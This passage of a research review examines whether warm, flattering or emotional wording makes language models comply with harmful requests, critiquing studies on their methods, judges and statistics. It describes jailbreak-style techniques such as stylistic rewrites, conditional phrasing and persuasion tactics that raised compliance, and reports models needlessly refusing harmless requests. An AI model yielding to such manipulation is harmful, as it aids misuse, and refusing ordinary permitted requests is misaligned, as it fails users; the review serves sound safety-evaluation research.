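An added sentence can still carry information about the user's intent. "Thanks, my students loved the last one" is warm, but it also suggests that the user is a teacher. A model that becomes more willing to help after reading it is using that evidence, perhaps too trustingly, and may still be considering the rest of the evidence. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests* (2026) tested cues of this kind by editing one feature of a request at a time. Changing the stated goal from misleading others to improving a document lowered the refusal rate across eight models only from 44.2% to 41%. However, this test used just 13 requests, and its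 margin of error ranged from a 9.6-point fall to a 5.8-point rise.

Warm prompts are usually longer than plain ones, and the extra words might affect refusals regardless of their tone. A comparison text of equal length with no emotional content controls for this. *Same Request, Different Boundary* (2026) includes such a control in its tests of how earlier conversation affects help with cybersecurity.

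Arousal is harder to separate from valence, because the obvious way to sound positive is to sound excited. *Under Pressure* (2026) gave a very small model tasks under eight emotional framings, with 20 runs each. The model passed all the visible tests in 10 runs when the prompt expressed approval, 9 under threat and 8 under urgency, but in only 1 when the prompt was calm. The effect of approval was closer to that of threat than to that of calm, which suggests that arousal may matter, since valence would predict the opposite. These results are a reason to control for arousal, but they support little beyond that because the study used few runs of a single model and did not involve refusals.

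Errors by the judge would matter less if they were the same in every tone. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the relation:

measured rate = (share of real successes caught × true rate) + (share of failures miscounted × (1 − true rate))

In their example, two systems both comply half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge counts 76% of real successes and 16% of failures as successes for one system, but 90% and 30% for the other. Two tones could produce a similar false difference, since warm prompts tend to draw warm answers and an answer's style affects judges. In *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025), rewriting harmful answers as stories raised the share that HarmBench's judge missed from 12% to 36%, although human readers still recognised the harm.

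The judge's instructions are another source of error. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) changed only the wording of these instructions, and the measured rate of harmful answers from one model ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Using the same instructions for every tone removes much of this problem within a study.

The largest distortion comes from counting a request as successful if any of its many versions works. Suppose a researcher sends each request once in a neutral tone and in 20 warm versions, and every attempt has an independent 5% chance of success. The neutral tone scores 5% and the warm tone 64%, even though tone has no effect. Some published comparisons are more lopsided. Chouldechova and colleagues describe one in which a method had 392 attempts per request and its rival had one. With 392 attempts, a 1% chance of success becomes 98%.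 They also sent unaltered harmful prompts to Llama 2, repeating each one 50 times with the model's randomness setting raised, and counted at least one success for 83% of the prompts. Repeated attempts also give the judge more chances to wrongly count a success, and *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that such mistakes account for much of the apparent success of some attacks.

### How many prompts a study needs

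Modern models refuse most plainly harmful requests, so a tone effect may be a difference between two small percentages. Suppose the true compliance rate is 5% in a neutral tone and 8% in a warm one. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists, and accept a 5% risk of reporting one that doesn't. A standard formula, which Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, adapts to language models, then gives the number of prompts for each tone:

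*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03² ≈ 1,055

The 1.96 reflects the accepted risk of a false finding, and the 0.84 reflects the power. The middle bracket is the random variation in yes-or-no outcomes at the two rates, and 0.03 is the difference to detect. With 400 separate requests per tone, the number of text requests in HarmBench, a study could reliably detect a rise from 5% to about 10%, but not a rise from 5% to 8%.

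Detecting small changes in sensitivity requires even more prompts. If a model starts from the neutral rates in the table above, detecting a fall of 0.25 in *d*′ requires about 1,400 harmful and 1,400 harmless prompts in each tone.

Researchers can reduce these numbers with a matched design, in which they send every request in both tones and analyse the change within each pair. Some requests are far more likely to be refused than others, but this variation cancels out because it affects both members of a pair. Suppose that of every 100 requests, the warm tone turns four refusals into compliance and one compliance into a refusal. The difference is still 3 points, but about 430 requests, each sent in both tones, are now enough.

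Collecting more answers to the same prompts averages out the randomness in a model's replies, but researchers need new prompts to reduce the error that comes from which prompts they happened to choose. In an example by Miller where prompts vary evenly in difficulty, a second answer to each prompt cuts the variance of the result by a third, and no number of extra answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Paraphrases of one request are not independent prompts, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats each question and all its paraphrases as a single unit when it estimates uncertainty.

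### Praise and threats on reasoning problems

*Sticks and Stones* (Joshi, Sharma and colleagues, ICML 2026) is one study of emotional wording large enough to detect small effects. It compared positive, negative and neutral prompts on four reasoning benchmarks, with 28,000 trials on five leading models (12,000 positive, 12,000 negative and 4,000 neutral). The emotional wording had three levels of intensity, and each question appeared in every kind of wording. The researchers fixed four hypotheses in advance. The main one concerned whether positive or negative prompts reduce accuracy more. Positive prompts should do so if praise makes models sycophantic, and negative prompts should if threats act like stress.

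Positive wording led to neither lower scrutiny nor greater leniency. Accuracy under positive and negative wording differed by 0.04 percentage points, with a margin of error from −0.34 to +0.42. This rules out a difference between praise and threats as large as the 2 to 5 points that earlier work on sycophancy and stress reported on comparable tasks. About half of the variation came from differences between questions, which matched designs remove.

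Prompts with praise and prompts with threats both scored 1.3 to 1.4 points below the neutral baseline of 88.9%. The drop was no longer statistically significant after Joshi and colleagues corrected for testing several hypotheses. If the drop is real, distraction by irrelevant text may explain it better than mood, since praise and threats had the same effect. A later control with unemotional distracting text was also consistent with distraction, but the researchers added it after seeing the main result and call it exploratory.

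The study measured accuracy, not refusal. Its results are evidence against the idea that praise makes models careless in general, but tone could affect refusals more than it affects accuracy on reasoning problems. A reasoning problem has the same answer whoever asks it, while the right response to a borderline request can depend on who is asking and why.

### A design that would isolate tone

A decisive experiment would use several hundred pairs of borderline requests, each with a harmful request and a harmless one that resembles it. The researcher would use a pilot run to choose the pairs, then keep their wording fixed. A short opening passage would set an excited, contented, anxious or sad tone, so that valence and arousal vary separately. Other versions would have an unemotional passage of the same length or no passage. Each tone would need several wordings, in case one phrase has an effect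 of its own.

The emotional passages would be about something unrelated to the request, such as the weather or a football result, and would reveal nothing about the user's purpose. A separate set would praise the model directly. If only the praise changed refusals, flattery would explain the change better than mood.

The model would answer every prompt the same fixed number of times, and all the answers would count. The judge would be given the request and the answer, but not the opening passage. People would check a sample of its verdicts for each tone, including answers it marked as refusals, to see whether its errors differ between tones.

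The researcher would decide on the analysis in advance, including how small a change in *d*′ would count as no effect. Comparing two batches of neutral prompts should show no difference, and a system prompt that urges caution should lower *c*. If either check failed, the researcher would need to repair the set-up before examining tone. Repeating the experiment under strict and permissive system prompts would show whether *d*′ stays stable when only the threshold changes.

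The human experiments suggest adding a condition in which the system prompt tells the model to judge whether the request is harmful before answering. Happy students regained at least some of their scrutiny when told to evaluate the arguments. If a pleasant tone affects a model in a similar way, *d*′ should fall after both the excited and the contented passages, and recover when the model is given this instruction.

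## Harmful requests rewritten in a warm or flattering style

In *Say It Differently* (November 2025), Srikant Panda and Avinash Rai tested tone on 16 models, with a looser design than the one above. They rewrote harmful requests in eleven styles, three of them friendly (kind, flattering and polite), and reported that changing the style can raise the compliance rate by up to 57 percentage points. The figure is accurate, but their counting method could produce a large rise even if friendliness had no effect.

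### Eleven styles compared

Panda and Rai took 200 requests from HarmBench, 156 from MultiJail and 156 from JailbreakHub, which collects jailbreak prompts that people have used in practice. They put each request into each style in two ways. A template added a fixed passage around the unchanged request. In a free rewrite, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rephrased the whole request in the chosen style, with instructions to keep the meaning. The models tested ranged from a very small version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to xAI's Grok 4. Each gave one answer per prompt, with the randomness setting at zero.

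These are the average compliance rates for each style across all the models:

| Style | HarmBench | MultiJail | JailbreakHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 13.8% | 6.9% | 12.2% |
| Fearful | 13.2% | 6.9% | 12.8% |
| Kind | 12.2% | 6.7% | 11.3% |
| Sad | 9.8% | 5.2% | 11.1% |
| Polite | 7.8% | 4.4% | 11.7% |
| Flattering | 7.3% | 5.1% | 12.2% |
| Desperate | 4.7% | 4.0% | 11.4% |
| Angry | 4.4% | 3.9% | 10.7% |
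| Threatening | 2.8% | 3.2% | 9.7% |
| Scolding | 2.7% | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Passive-aggressive | 2.3% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

Kind requests succeeded more often than angry ones, as the compliance claim predicts. But valence does not explain the ranking of styles on HarmBench, because fearful requests succeeded as often as kind ones, and sad requests succeeded more often than flattering ones. Arousal doesn't explain it either, because fear and anger are both unpleasant, high-arousal emotions, yet fearful requests succeeded three times as often as angry ones. The clearest pattern is that requests hostile towards the model had low success rates. If pleasant wording worked by putting the model into something like a good mood, flattery should have been among the most effective styles, but it ranked sixth.

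### Where the 57 points come from

The headline result comes from one model, Llama 3.2 3B, which fulfilled 7.0% of the HarmBench requests in their original wording and 64.5% after free rewriting. Across all 16 models, the average rose from 10.4% with the original wording to 19.8% with templates and 36.1% with free rewrites. However, the average for a single style is 7.4%, and the highest for any style is 13.8%. The most likely explanation is that the larger figures count a request as fulfilled if any of its eleven versions worked.

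The reported rates support this reading. Every HarmBench rate that Panda and Rai give for an individual model is a multiple of 0.5%, which is one request out of 200. If they had counted all 2,200 restyled versions separately, the rates would be multiples of about 0.05%. They also say the largest rises show that "at least one linguistic style" gets past a model's safeguards.

Each request was tried once in its original wording and eleven times in restyled versions. If each restyled version had an independent 7.4% chance of success, 57% of requests would succeed at least once. The real average is lower, presumably because the same few requests tend to succeed in several styles. The study did not include eleven neutral paraphrases of each request, which would have made the comparison fair.

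On HarmBench, a single flattering version appears less successful than neutral wording, at 7.3% against 10.4%. Politeness also appears less successful, and kindness slightly more. These comparisons are valid only if both sets of results share a denominator, and the paper does not give one for the style averages.

The study leaves open whether flattery raises compliance above neutral wording. On JailbreakHub, the original wording succeeded 32.1% of the time, but no style in the table exceeds 12.8%. Either all eleven styles cut compliance by more than half, or the style averages use a larger denominator than the original-wording figure. The first seems unlikely, since the templates left the original text intact. On MultiJail, flattery succeeded 5.1% of the time, almost the same as the original wording's 4.9%. The study is better evidence that flattery works less well than curiosity or fear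 on HarmBench, because those figures come from the same table.

The judge's labels are another source of uncertainty. GPT-4.1 labelled each answer "ethical" or "unethical", and an offensive or biased remark could count as unethical even if the answer didn't carry out the request. Two people checked 400 answers from GPT-4o mini and Cohere's Command R+. GPT-4.1 agreed with them on 92.5%, missed harmful content in 6% (24 answers) and raised a false alarm in 1.5%. GPT-4.1's rates of unethical answers for the two models imply that it marked only about 69 of the 400 as unethical, so the 24 misses would be more than a quarter of the harmful answers. The check also covered only answers to the original wording, so it could not have revealed whether warm or fearful prompts drew answers in a style that misled the judge.

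### A rewrite changes more than the tone

Free rewrites scored higher than templates on HarmBench for 15 of the 16 models. Panda and Rai suggest that the rewrites are harder to tell from innocent questions because they more closely resemble natural conversation. But the rewrites also change the request itself, which probably explains some of the gap.

Safety-trained models are unreliable at rewriting harmful requests. According to *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), they tend to refuse the task or distort the request. That study created its paraphrases by using translation software to translate each request into another language and back.

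A small change in what a request asks for can greatly affect whether a model answers it. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* tested this by rewriting requests that models had refused so that they asked for an explanation of the same topic instead of usable content. The models answered 263 of the 265 rewrites every time, compared with about 29 expected if the rewriting had made no difference. Answering may well have been right, since an explanation is often harmless where instructions would not be. But a rewrite meant to sound kind or curious could easily make the same change and gain compliance that way.

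Grammar could also explain the differences between styles. Panda and Rai print one request in all eleven styles. The curious, fearful, kind and sad versions are all hypothetical questions, while the flattering, desperate and hostile versions are closer to direct demands. The four styles with hypothetical versions also have the highest HarmBench rates. One example is weak evidence, and the style averages may include templates, but separate evidence shows that grammatical form can have this effect without any emotion.

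In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) studied how grammatical mood, such as command or question, affects compliance with harmful requests. They had a model rewrite 100 harmful requests, and 100 harmless ones on related subjects, in seven grammatical forms besides the original command. All 16 models they tested complied most often with harmful requests in the conditional. Compliance was 15 to 71 percentage points higher than for plain commands, although a request counted as fulfilled if any of ten attempts worked. Questions also drew more harmful answers than commands did, whereas Xie and colleagues had found a slight effect in the opposite direction. The influence of grammar therefore seems to vary between sets of prompts and models.

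Klerings and colleagues included harmless requests, which makes it possible to separate leniency from lower scrutiny. Google's Gemma 2 2B refused 98 of the harmful requests and 30 of the harmless ones when they were phrased as statements, but 76 and 8 when they were phrased in the conditional. Sensitivity (*d*′) fell from 2.58 to 2.11, a difference that could be chance with so few requests. The criterion (*c*) rose from −0.76 to 0.35, so the model mostly became more lenient. Activations in several models support this, because they distinguished harmful from harmless requests about equally well in every grammatical form.

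If grammar accounts for part of the ranking in *Say It Differently*, kindness may rank higher and anger lower partly because of how those requests were phrased. The templates are a partial check because they never change the request's grammar, but the paper does not list their results by style.

### Rewriting the style away

Panda and Rai also tested a defence, style neutralisation, in which GPT-4.1 rewrites each prompt in a neutral style before the target model receives it. With Llama 3.3 70B on HarmBench, neutralisation cut the compliance rate from 63.0% to 14.0%, close to the 10.5% for the original wording. The average across all 16 models fell from 36.1% to 11.0%, close to the original 10.4%.

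The researchers take this as causal evidence that style itself, rather than incidental paraphrasing, produces much of the effect. The result shows that something in the restyled prompts raised compliance and that a second rewrite can remove it. It is weaker evidence that emotional tone was responsible, because a neutral rewrite can also turn a hypothetical question back into a plain one. It also makes the eleven versions of a request nearly identical, so even if each request still had eleven attempts, they would amount to little more than one.

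Results on the other two collections add to the doubt. Neutralised JailbreakHub prompts succeeded 5.7% of the time, compared with 32.1% for the originals, so GPT-4.1 must have removed more than the added tone. It probably also deleted some of the tricks that made these prompts jailbreaks. On MultiJail, neutralised prompts still succeeded more often than the originals, at 7.6% against 4.9%.

Panda and Rai give no separate neutralisation results for kind, polite or flattering prompts, so their test cannot show how much of the fall came from removing friendliness. The test also included no harmless requests, so a company installing such a filter could not tell from it how often the filter would garble ordinary messages, especially those in which the user's distress is part of what the model needs to respond to.

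### Polite requests for disinformation

Earlier models did respond to politeness in a more direct comparison. Vinay and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional prompting amplifies disinformation generation in AI large language models*, tested four OpenAI models, the newest being a June 2023 version of GPT-4. Every prompt described Sam, an invented bad person who likes to spread disinformation, and asked for a social media post that Sam could write about one of eleven topics, such as vaccines, climate change or the flat Earth. The request was polite, neutral or impolite. Two of the researchers checked all 19,800 posts by hand for false or misleading content.

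For the two newer models, the researchers also varied the system prompt, describing the model either as "an AI assistant" or as "a helpful assistant". The share of answers that contained disinformation was:

| Model | System prompt | Polite | Neutral | Impolite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci-002 | None | 78% | 67% | 59% |
| davinci-003 | None | 90% | 86% | 44% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | AI assistant | 94% | 77% | 28% |
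| gpt-3.5-turbo | Helpful assistant | 96% | 96% | 94% |
| gpt-4 | AI assistant | 100% | 99% | 94% |
| gpt-4 | Helpful assistant | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Polite wording raised compliance in the three older models, but in two of them rude wording lowered it by far more. With gpt-3.5-turbo as a plain "AI assistant", polite wording added 17 points and impolite wording removed 49. For davinci-003, the gain was 4 points and the loss was 42. This agrees with *Say It Differently*, where hostile styles did worst and politeness was unremarkable. GPT-4 complied almost every time, so politeness could barely raise its compliance further.

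Vinay and colleagues chose their wording in a way that favoured the result they expected. They asked gpt-3.5-turbo for one polite prompt that was likely to succeed and one impolite prompt that was unlikely to. They used a single wording for each tone, so the roughly 1,100 posts behind each percentage all answer one sentence with the topic changed. The polite wording was a question, the neutral one was a command, and the impolite one added a complaint about lack of time. Any of these differences could have contributed to the result.

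A low rate of false posts doesn't necessarily mean that the model often refused, because accurate posts also lowered the rate. The request itself never asked for falsehoods, which were implied only by the description of Sam. A rude prompt may sometimes have led the model to disregard that description and write an accurate post.

The system prompt had a more striking effect than politeness. Calling gpt-3.5-turbo "helpful" raised its rate on impolite requests from 28% to 94%. Rates cannot go above 100%, but that ceiling explains only part of the effect. If the word had made the model more lenient by the same amount in every tone, the gap between polite and impolite requests would have stayed the same after conversion with the function *z*, but it shrank from 2.1 to 0.2. The "helpful" description seems to have removed most of the drop in the rate caused by rudeness.

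The paper describes this condition in two ways. The methods section gives the short prompt about a helpful assistant, while the results section mentions an assistant helping researchers to combat disinformation. If the models received the longer version, the prompt also gave a respectable reason to comply, so the results don't show that helpfulness alone caused the change.

### Tone mixed with a reason, and newer rewriting studies

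*When Kindness Fails*, a preprint, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o with 108 prompts that combined emotional language with moral reframing and presented dangerous questions as fiction, educational concern or a matter of personal safety. GPT-4o fully complied with several of them, including some about illegal activity, in a warm and validating tone. These results can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of the justifications, which a model may accept however the user sounds. Isolating the effect of emotion would require testing the same justifications in unemotional language.

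Research on 2026 models has concentrated on literary and other unusual styles. The *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (2026) rewrites harmful requests in unfamiliar rhetorical forms and reports compliance 51.3 points higher than for the original prompts. Compliance rose for models from every provider tested, so recent leading models are still highly sensitive to the wording of harmful requests. This makes an effect of warmth plausible, but the rewritten prompts differ from the originals in rhetorical form rather than warmth.

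*Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (2026) examined why poetic rewrites succeed by removing poetic devices one at a time. No single device was necessary or sufficient, and the effect came from an accumulation of odd phrasing and substituted words. Elaborately kind or fearful rewrites could work the same way, with emotion only a source of unusual wording. But oddness cannot fully explain the ranking in *Say It Differently*, because threats did worse than compliments, though they are hardly a more ordinary thing to say to a chat model. *When Style Breaks Safety* (Xiao et al., 2026) suggests nearly the opposite explanation, linking the rise in compliance to styles that overlap with a model's training data.

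Neither Panda and Rai nor Vinay and colleagues sent harmless requests in the same tones, so their results cannot separate leniency from lower scrutiny. Testing harmless requests can change the conclusion. In *EmoRSS*, Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026) put an emotional sentence in front of unchanged requests, and two small models refused more of the harmless ones but showed no consistent change on the harmful ones.

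## Praise and emotion added to an unchanged request

Adding a sentence to a harmful request avoids the main weakness of rewriting, which often changes the request itself even when the rewriter has careful instructions. *Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (2026) used Claude Fable 5.1 to rewrite requests in batches of 50, with instructions to change one feature, such as the stated goal, and keep everything else. Depending on the feature, only 13 to 39 of the 50 rewrites made the intended change without altering the other features linked to refusal.

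A sentence added to an unchanged request can still reveal something about the user. In the same study, stating the user's motivation raised the refusal rate from 55% to 63%. Few experimenters have managed to write a sentence that expresses only a feeling.

### Nine phrases in front of harmful requests

An experiment posted online in October 2025 added each of nine short phrases to the start of the 440 SORRY-Bench requests. The flattering phrase told the model that it was the best at this and asked whether it could handle the task. Others threatened to end the session, claimed urgency, appealed to guilt or promised a favour in return. An "expert" phrase told the model to answer rigorously, like someone with a doctorate. The experimenter ran the whole set 16 times on six models, a small and a large one from each of OpenAI's gpt-oss, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 families.

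The table shows how compliance changed relative to the bare requests. The last row is an average calculated from the published figures.

| Added phrase | GPT | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery | −33.4% | −13.9% | −14.9% |
| Threat | −34.0% | −13.1% | −36.3% |
| Take a deep breath | −27.6% | +5.7% | −9.2% |
| Expert | −30.0% | +18.5% | +40.5% |
| Average of all phrases except flattery and expert | −33.8% | −10.5% | −13.5% |

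These are relative changes, so a fall of a third could be from 30% to 20% or from 3% to 2%.

Contrary to the compliance claim, flattery lowered compliance in all three families, but its effect was similar to that of the other phrases. In the GPT models, every phrase lowered compliance, by 28% to 41%, and flattery's effect was almost exactly average. The most likely cause is therefore something the phrases share, such as an extra sentence before the request. Perhaps an opening that pushes the model to help makes the request look more like a jailbreak. The experiment did not include an unemotional phrase of the same length, which would have helped to test this.

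The smaller falls may be due to chance. The relative standard error on the SORRY-Bench results was about 18%, which is larger than flattery's effect in the Llama and Qwen models. Only the expert phrase raised compliance reliably (p = 0.0024, averaged over all the models). Even that increase may not mean that the models were more willing to help, because the phrase requires precision, which could have turned a vague answer into one substantial enough to qualify as fulfilment on SORRY-Bench.

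### Praise as a persuasion technique

Praise did raise compliance in a better-known experiment. In *Call Me A Jerk*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested whether seven techniques that persuade people also work on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The techniques come from the work of the psychologist Robert Cialdini, a co-author, and include citing an authority, claiming that time is short and getting agreement to a smaller request first. The user asked the model either to call them a jerk or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anaesthetic. For each technique, the researchers wrote a control prompt of similar length and tone without the technique. They ran every prompt 1,000 times, for 28,000 conversations.

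Across all the techniques, compliance rose from 33.3% to 72.0%, but most of them involve no praise, so this average is a poor guide to the effect of friendliness. The relevant technique is "liking", in which the user called the model impressive compared with other language models. In the control, the user called humans impressive compared with other animals. Praising the model raised compliance with the insult request from 28.3% to 49.6%. Compliance with the lidocaine request was 99.9% in the control and 99.6% with praise, so there was almost no room for an increase.

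Both versions contain admiring words, so pleasant vocabulary alone cannot explain the 21-point difference on the insult. The result is better evidence for an effect of flattery than of cheerful wording in general. But the insult is a weak test of harm, since the user asks to be insulted and says it is fine. All 1,000 conversations in each group used the same sentence. The experiment measured the effect of that compliment precisely, but another compliment might have a different effect.

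The larger follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), used requests closer to real harm. The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six regulated substances, chosen because the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with them. All three models reasoned before answering. Over 126,000 conversations, compliance rose from 35.3% to 51.3% across the seven techniques. Liking raised it from 19% to 26%. Liking and reciprocity had the smallest effects.

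The compliment in the follow-up also implied that the model had already given this kind of help. The user thanked the model for explaining synthesis procedures so clearly, while in the control the user mentioned only that the model had discussed them before. This hint resembles the commitment technique, in which the model first answers an easier request of the same type. Commitment raised compliance from 47% to 83%, so some of the 7-point rise for liking may come from the hint.

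Both studies also make it possible to compare praise with no added text at all, because the control for commitment was simply the bare request:

| Models and request | Bare request | Liking control | Praise for the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, insult | 18.8% | 28.3% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4o mini, lidocaine | 0.7% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| Three reasoning models, regulated substances | 47% | 19% | 26% |

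For the newer models, praise raised compliance above the rate for the control sentence, but compliance stayed well below the rate for the bare question. The comparison with the bare question is rougher than the one the researchers designed, because the liking prompts also told the model that it was a chemistry student, and the published example of the bare question is from Claude Haiku 4.5 only. Still, adding this friendly opening to a plain question would probably have made these models less helpful.

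### The "parahuman" reading

Meincke and colleagues call the models "parahuman", meaning that the models respond to social pressure much as people do, despite having no human biology or experience. They suggest that the models learned this from human writing and feedback.

The consistency of the 2026 results is the best evidence for this reading. Every technique raised compliance relative to its control in all three models, and 19 of the 21 increases were statistically significant. If models only reacted to wording at random, each technique would be as likely to lower compliance as to raise it, and the chance of all seven raising it would be less than 1%. This argument assumes that the researchers did not choose the wordings because those wordings had raised compliance in early trials.

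The controls in the 2025 study are a problem for the parahuman reading. None of them used the persuasion technique it was paired with, yet compliance across the seven controls ranged from 0.7% to 99.9% for the lidocaine request and from 2.1% to 90.4% for the insult. Incidental differences in wording thus mattered at least as much as persuasion did. It is hard to guess which differences were responsible, because the control with 99.9% compliance introduced the request as a chemistry question, but another control that also mentioned chemistry got under 5%.

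A simpler explanation is that refusal depends heavily on surface features of the prompt. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* describes refusal as a decision that rephrasing can change even when the content stays the same. If models respond to praise as people do, most sincere-sounding compliments should have a similar effect, whereas if they respond to surface features, one compliment might raise compliance and the next lower it. Testing dozens of compliments would help to settle which explanation is right, but each of these studies used one basic wording.

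The effects also differ in size from those usually found in people. Meincke and colleagues note that the effects on GPT-4o mini were about ten times larger than is typical in social science. The effects were smaller in a pilot with the larger GPT-4o. Compliance stayed at or near 0% or 100% for 22 of the 49 combinations of technique and request, and rose from 23% to 33% in the rest.

The reasoning models' deliberation offers a closer parallel with people, who become harder to persuade once they notice a tactic. In the liking condition, one model wrote, "The user is trying to butter me up". To show that the same is true of models, researchers would need to compare how often models complied when they identified the flattery and when they did not.

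Even if the parahuman reading is right, it supports the claim about compliance more than the claims about mood or scrutiny, because praise can persuade people without changing their mood.

### Distress and calm

Miao and colleagues tested emotion without praise. They presented each of 512 requests, half of them harmful, once with an "emotional" opening and once with a "regular" one. The emotional openings all express distress, such as racing thoughts, a knotted stomach or overwhelming anxiety. In the regular openings, the user is calm. The study did not test joyful or excited openings, or requests without an opening.

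Llama 3.1 8B refused 17.19% of the 128 harmless requests after a calm opening and 21.35% after a distressed one, a difference of only about five requests. It fulfilled none of the harmful requests in either case. Qwen3-8B's refusals of harmless requests rose much more, from 6.25% to 22.91%, while its compliance with harmful requests fell from 1.56% to 0.52%. Qwen3 mainly became less lenient, with the criterion *c* falling from −0.31 to −0.91.

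Calm is a pleasant emotion, so these results can also be read as a comparison between pleasant and unpleasant wording. Pleasant wording came with fewer needless refusals and almost no extra harmful help. This is mild evidence that pleasant wording doesn't make a model careless, although the distressed wording may have caused the whole difference.

Some of the extra refusals look like a reaction to what the opening reveals about the user. When the user sounded calm, Qwen3 wrote a short story about a character who uses heroin, but when the user reported strong anxiety, it refused and suggested a support group. It seems to have treated the anxiety as a sign that the user might be at risk, rather than taking on the user's mood.

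In *FreakOut-LLM*, Kuznetsov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put the emotion in the system prompt instead. Ten models each received a passage of about 200 tokens (words or pieces of words), followed by one of 520 plainly harmful requests. Five passages were stressful first-person stories, such as a combat ambush or a home invasion. Six were relaxing, such as a trip to a tropical beach, and two were neutral, including instructions for a vacuum cleaner. The judge that scored the responses was not shown the passage.

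| System prompt | Answers | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,200 | 1.81% |
| Neutral | 10,400 | 1.58% |
| Relaxing | 31,200 | 1.61% |
| Stressful | 26,000 | 2.61% |

Relaxation made no detectable difference compared with the neutral passages (p = 0.84). If the answers are treated as independent, the margin of error on the difference is −0.25 to +0.31 percentage points, so a calm, pleasant context had at most a small effect on compliance with these requests. Stress raised compliance by about one percentage point. The increase was significant in five of the ten models and largest relative to the neutral rate in Qwen3-8B, where compliance rose from 1.25% to 3.77%.

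Kuznetsov and colleagues also estimated each open model's "psychological state" by measuring how likely it was to give particular answers to standard questionnaires about anxiety, depression and stress. Across the passages, scores and compliance were strongly correlated (an absolute value above 0.7 for every questionnaire), which they take as a sign that the induced state drives the effect. But most of this correlation comes from the difference between the stressful passages and all the others. Among the ten versions of the stressful stories, the correlation between stress score and compliance is about −0.1. The military story produced the highest stress scores but only moderate compliance. The stressful stories are also more violent than the neutral passages, which could affect a model's answers independently of any emotion.

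None of the passages was both pleasant and exciting. *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025) comes closer, and reports that models made to act joyful were much more vulnerable to jailbreaks than neutral or angry ones. This is consistent with the result for relaxation, because joy is usually higher in arousal. The researchers also induced the emotion in the model itself, whereas a friendly user only expresses one.

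### The same words in a happy voice

With speech, an experimenter can change the emotion of a request without adding a word. In *Investigating Safety Vulnerabilities of Large Audio-Language Models under Speaker Emotional Variations*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a speech generator to read 520 harmful requests aloud in neutral, happy, angry, disgusted, fearful and sad voices. They kept the speaker's other characteristics fixed, and at least three listeners had to agree on the emotion in each non-neutral recording. They then tested ten audio-language models on the recordings.

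On average, 20.1% of answers to happy voices were unsafe, compared with 19.9% for neutral voices. Seven models gave unsafe answers more often to the happy voice, and three did so less often. Four models gave unsafe answers so often that they dominate these averages. In the other six, 2.5% of answers to the happy voice were unsafe, compared with 1.7% for the neutral voice.

In the same six models, the angry, disgusted, fearful and sad voices also drew more unsafe answers than the neutral voice, with averages from 2.0% to 2.8%. Any departure from a neutral voice seems to have weakened these models' refusals slightly, so the increase with a pleasant voice doesn't clearly support the compliance claim. Feng and colleagues likewise found that no single emotion was the most dangerous for every model.

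### Friendlier answers without more harmful help

Positive wording may make a model more agreeable without affecting its refusals. *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity* (Patel, Liang and colleagues, 2026) added joyful, encouraging, angry or insecure sentences to requests for feedback on arguments, mathematics and poems. GPT-4o mini answered each request with and without the addition, then judged which of its two answers was more positive. A score of 0.5 means no difference, and the researchers treat a higher score as more sycophantic, meaning the model agrees with or pleases the user too much.

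When a model wrote the added sentences, scores were 0.52 to 0.66 for joy and 0.61 to 0.73 for encouragement, depending on the subject. Angry sentences scored 0.50 to 0.56. The pattern was weaker when people wrote the sentences, with encouragement scoring 0.39 to 0.53. The measure can't distinguish flattery from good manners, so a cheerful reply to a cheerful user would count as more sycophantic even if it gave the poem the same verdict.

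Toxicity scores fell by about 1.3% when prompts included model-written joyful sentences and by 1.9% when they included angry ones. Patel and colleagues describe these scores as ratings of the prompts, so they may have fallen only because an extra sentence diluted the offensive text. The researchers did not measure refusals or test whether the differences were statistically significant.

Even a real increase in sycophancy does not necessarily weaken refusal. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, interventions that raised sycophancy barely changed how often models refused direct harmful requests, and interventions that lowered it did not consistently strengthen refusal. Warmer feedback after a user praises a model therefore does not show that the model would also be more willing to help with something dangerous.

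### Why the studies disagree

The results on praise differ partly because the experiments used different comparisons. The October 2025 experiment compared a flattering phrase with no phrase and found less compliance with the flattery. Meincke and colleagues compared a compliment with another sentence and found more compliance with the compliment. In their three reasoning models, both results could hold if an added opening lowers compliance and a compliment in that opening restores some of it.

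GPT-4o mini doesn't fit this pattern, because both the control sentence and the praise raised its compliance above the rate for the bare request. Its age probably isn't the whole reason, since Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 also date from 2024. A more likely reason is that in its prompts the user asked for a favour and, in the insult version, consented to the insult, while the flattering phrase in the other experiment did little more than praise the model.

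The results for distress and stress also seem to conflict, even though both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. Distressed openings led to no extra harmful help in Miao and colleagues' test, while stressful stories raised compliance by more than two percentage points in each of these models in Kuznetsov and colleagues' test. One possible reason is that an anxious user gives the model someone to comfort or protect, while a system-prompt story about an ambush does not. Sample size matters too, since a two-point change among 128 harmful requests is two or three answers.

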